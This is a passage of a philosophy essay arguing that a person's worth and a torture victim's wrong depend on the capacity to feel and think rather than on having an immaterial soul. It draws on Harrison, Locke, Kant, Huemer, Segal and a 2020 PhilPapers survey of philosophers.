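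3. Imagine that you turn out to have no body. You look down and see nothing, a mirror shows only the wall behind you, and you can glide through walls. It still seems wrong for people to break their promises to you or speak ill of you behind your back.
4. If only physical things could have experiences, people ought to find this case confusing, because they would have to think of you as both present and absent. But their intuitions are as clear as ever.
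5. The simplest explanation is that whatever has your experiences and your worth is the kind of thing that can exist with or without a body. So it isn't physical.

Harrison says that anyone who thought less of you for lacking a body would be guilty of "bodyism". He is surely right that you would still matter. But he admits that this doesn't strictly prove his conclusion, because there are other explanations. For instance, anything capable of conscious experience might have worth, and both brains and immaterial things might be capable of it.

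He rejects this explanation as needlessly complicated. He compares it to a detective's theory that a single trail of bloody footprints was left by two killers in identical shoes, walking in each other's steps. But the detective has to believe in an extra killer, while someone who thinks worth goes with the capacity for experience doesn't have to believe in immaterial minds. She only has to think that they would matter if they existed. If worth doesn't depend on what a mind is made of, the fact that immaterial minds would matter doesn't show that human minds are immaterial.

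Harrison considers a similar objection about time travel. People might have clear intuitions about what a time traveller should do, even if time travel is impossible. He says these intuitions would show that it makes no moral difference when an act takes place, not that time travel is possible. By the same reasoning, our intuitions about a person without a body may show only that having a body makes no difference to a person's worth. Harrison replies that it obviously matters morally what kind of thing has our experiences, because that thing is what has worth. But this assumes that the thing has worth because of what it consists of rather than what it can feel and do.

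Harrison also appeals to introspection. When he looks inwards, he seems to find a thing without shape, size or colour that is having his experiences. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume looked for such a thing in himself and found only particular perceptions, such as heat, cold, love or hatred. Even for people who share Harrison's impression, it may not show much, since a brain might have no way of sensing its own shape.

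People who reject Harrison's conclusion can still use the second step of his argument. If people keep their worth while unconscious, a man who rapes an unconscious woman is mistreating someone who matters as much as she ever did, and a materialist can say this as easily as a dualist.

### The same person in a different substance

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke says that being a person does not depend on whether one is made of "spiritual or material" substance. He defines a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same being at different times. For him, the self is whatever is conscious of pleasure and pain and cares about its own happiness.

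Locke distinguishes between a substance, a human being and a person. A human being is a living animal that stays the same while its matter changes, as a colt stays the same animal when it grows into a horse. A person stays the same as long as the same consciousness continues. If someone's consciousness went with a severed little finger, Locke argues, the finger would be the person and would have nothing more to do with the rest of the body.

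Locke then challenges people who believe that only an immaterial thing can think to show why a person couldn't survive the replacement of their soul, if an animal can survive the replacement of its matter. Suppose every soul wore out overnight and a new one took over all its memories, plans and affections. The prisoner would wake up with a burned hand and remember the interrogator who burned it, so the change of soul would be a poor defence for the torture.

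Huemer thinks it matters very much which soul someone has, because he concludes that being the same person means having the same soul. If someone gradually replaced every atom in a body, he says, we could choose whether to call it the same body, but whether someone is the same person can't be up to us. A prisoner who hears that his captors will torture somebody tomorrow wants to know whether it will be him, and a decision about how to use words couldn't settle that.

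This is a stronger argument for souls than Harrison's, because it is hard to believe that there might be no fact about whether you will be in agony tomorrow. But even if it succeeds, the soul explains only who the victim is, not why torture is worse than a punch, since Huemer would need the same soul to explain who was burned in the brawl.

Locke also thought morality didn't need proof that souls are immaterial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his *Essay*, he thought God could have given matter the power to think. He found this no harder to understand than how movements in the body could cause pain in an immaterial soul. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke, John (1632–1704)* (1998), he wanted to stay neutral on whether souls are immaterial. Wilson thinks he suspected that people are wholly material. Still, he didn't separate morality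 from religion, since he relied on God to reward and punish people after death.

Locke's account of what a person is helps less here. He says that punishing Socrates awake for what he thought in his sleep, and was never conscious of, would be as unfair as punishing one twin for what the other did. If a person extends only as far as their consciousness, the woman in the undiscovered case may not have been there to be wronged, since she was never conscious of what happened. Locke could answer that her body was still part of her, because it was alive and she would be conscious of it again when she woke. But a woman with advanced dementia may have forgotten most of her past, and she has still had one life. It is better to keep Locke's claim that the substance doesn't matter without accepting that memory decides who someone is.

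### Dignity without a proof of the soul

In his *Groundwork* of 1785, Kant based people's dignity on their rational nature, which lets them recognise moral laws and act on them. He wrote that a being with dignity has no substitute, unlike a thing with a price. He meant his account to apply to any rational being, human or not, so it can't depend on facts about human bodies. It doesn't depend on proving that people have souls either, because he had argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that nobody can prove this.

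One popular proof of an immaterial soul relied on the unity of thought. If ten people each think of one word of a line of poetry, none of them has thought of the whole line. Defenders of the proof concluded that whatever thinks of the whole line must be a single thing without parts, and therefore not a body. Kant answered that many things acting together might produce one thought, as the movements of a body's parts add up to the movement of the whole. The word "I" stands for a single thinker in every thought a person has, but this doesn't show what the thinker is.

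Kant also imagined a series of substances that passed on their thoughts the way a rolling ball can pass on all its motion to another ball it strikes. The last substance would be aware of everything the others had thought as if it had thought it all itself. So even a perfect sense of having always been the same person wouldn't prove that one had always been the same soul.

Kant gives less support on free will to those who think agency needs no soul. He dismissed the compatibilism of his day as a "wretched subterfuge". He thought natural causes determine everything that people can observe, including human behaviour, but that anyone deciding what to do has to regard herself as free. To allow for this freedom, he held that the world may be different in itself from how it appears to us. He also thought morality gave people good reason to believe in life after death, but not knowledge of it. A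 dualist can fairly say that Kant left plenty of room for the soul. But if Kant was right, a prisoner can complain that his torturer violated his dignity without first proving that he has a soul.

### A person without a soul and a soul without a mind

We can test whether the soul matters in itself by imagining someone who lacks a soul but has everything that usually goes with one. Suppose scientists invent a reliable soul detector and find that one man, unlike everyone else, has no soul. He feels pain and fear, loves his children, thinks about what to do and sometimes changes his mind. An interrogator uses the detector to confirm that he has no soul, then burns his hand until he betrays a friend.

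The interrogator has used the man's agony to make him act against someone he cares about. It would be outrageous for the interrogator to plead that he had first checked the detector and found no soul. It is hard to see what extra complaint a prisoner with a soul would have after going through exactly the same thing.

A dualist may reply that a man without a soul could not feel pain. If pain can exist only in a soul, then a body without one might scream and pull its hand away, but nobody would be suffering. Such a body would be what philosophers call a zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves just like a person but has no experiences. The dualist is entitled to this reply, because she and the materialist disagree about whether something physical could feel pain.

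But she would then be saying that the soul matters because it makes feeling and thought possible. She could still agree that the man would be wronged if he could feel and think. Harrison should take the case seriously even if he believes it is impossible, since he allows that intuitions about impossible cases can show what matters morally. A religious dualist might say that the man would be wronged less gravely because he has no immortal soul, but she would have to explain why it would be permissible for the interrogator to care less about equal agony in someone whose life will end sooner.

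Now suppose the detector finds a soul that isn't connected to any body. It has never thought, felt or wanted anything, and it never will. An interrogator couldn't torture it. He couldn't hurt or frighten it, and it has no will for him to break. He couldn't override its authority either, because it could never permit or refuse anything.

Some dualists would deny that this thing is a soul. Segal defines a soul as an immaterial thing that thinks, so something that never thinks doesn't qualify. Locke (1975), by contrast, thought a soul needn't always be thinking. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he jokes that he has "one of those dull Souls" that isn't always aware of having ideas. He compares a soul's thinking to a body's movement, which needn't be constant.

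Huemer would object to the word "never". He believes that everyone has lived infinitely many lives and will live infinitely many more, and that between lives people are unconscious souls without bodies. During these periods their welfare is zero, because they experience neither good nor bad. But they are still people, and he thinks others can harm them. This would explain how a man's death can be bad for him, since he still exists and is missing out on being conscious.

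Few people will accept the rest of Huemer's theory, but this part is reasonable if one accepts that souls exist. A soul waiting for its next life would be like a woman in a deep sleep, who can be wronged even though she feels nothing, because she has lived a life of her own and will wake up to more of it. A soul that never thinks or feels has no such life, and it is hard to see how anyone could wrong it. Followers of Aquinas may say that even this soul has a blocked capacity to reason, but then they too are appealing to a capacity.

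### Feeling without a soul

Torture seems to require a victim who can feel. If the prisoner were a zombie, burning his hand might make him say his friend's name, but there would be no pain for the interrogator to turn against him. It is much less clear whether someone could wrong a zombie in other ways, such as by breaking a promise to it. An unconscious person differs from a zombie because she has a conscious life, even though she isn't conscious at the moment.

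Needing consciousness doesn't by itself mean needing a soul. Huemer argues that someone who had never seen blue could learn every physical fact about the brain of a person looking at it and still not know what blue looks like. Similarly, a doctor born unable to feel pain could know everything about the nerves in the prisoner's hand without knowing how the burn felt to him. Huemer concludes that there is more to an experience than its physical side.

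If he is right, property dualism is enough to explain both the prisoner's pain and why the interrogator's act is torture. Huemer thinks that anyone who already denies that the world is purely physical loses little by adding a soul. That may be so, but they don't need a soul to explain what is wrong with the burn.

### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, a research database for philosophers, last surveyed the profession in 2020. Its *Survey Results* cover 1,785 respondents, although not everyone answered every question. The percentages include people who only leaned towards an answer. They don't add up to 100, because people could also choose several answers or give a different one.

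| Question | What respondents accepted or leaned towards |
|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% |
| What is consciousness? | Functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8%, eliminativism 5% |
| Is there free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism 59%; yes, but it isn't compatible 19%; no 11% |
| What makes someone the same person over time? | Psychology 44%, biology 19%, some further fact 15% |
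| Could there be zombies? | Conceivable but impossible 37%, possible 24%, inconceivable 16% |

Functionalists define a mental state such as pain by what it does, while identity theorists think it is a brain state. The 22% who favoured dualism include property dualists, so the share who believe in an immaterial soul is probably smaller. The existence of souls would fit the "further fact" view of personal identity, but one can hold that view without believing in souls.

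Stuart's claim that materialism rules out free will would surprise most of these philosophers. Roughly three-quarters of them believe in free will and about half think the mind is physical, so at least a quarter must believe both. Even if everyone who denied free will were a physicalist, only about a fifth of the physicalists would deny it. This doesn't prove Stuart wrong, since philosophers have often agreed on things that turned out to be false, but he needs to argue for his claim rather than assume it.

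A narrow majority of the philosophers surveyed favored physicalism, and 62% of those who answered a separate question thought there was a "hard problem" of consciousness, which is the problem of explaining why what happens in a brain should feel like anything. Many philosophers evidently think physicalists have something difficult left to explain, even if they don't believe in souls themselves.

Dualists have continued to defend the soul since the survey, though they disagree a good deal among themselves. In 2023 Segal and the philosopher Eric Olson published a debate called *Do We Have a Soul?*, in which Segal argued that he is a soul and Olson that there are none. In *Body and Soul*, Segal draws on Jewish sources to develop a very different kind of dualism. On this view, people have souls and may need them to think or to choose freely, but a person could survive losing her soul and could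 not survive losing her body.

He argues that every adult was once an embryo, and that an embryo without a nervous system can't yet have any connection with a soul. So a person exists before her soul is part of her. He compares the person to a servant in a Talmudic parable, and the soul to the fine clothes that a king lends his servants and later asks them to return.

On this view, a rapist attacks a woman's body, the part of her that she can't exist without, even if she is unconscious and even if her soul has temporarily left it. Huemer instead believes that she has always existed and will outlast every body she ever has. He would still have to say that the rapist wronged her, because she has only one body while she is alive and she never agreed to let the rapist use it.
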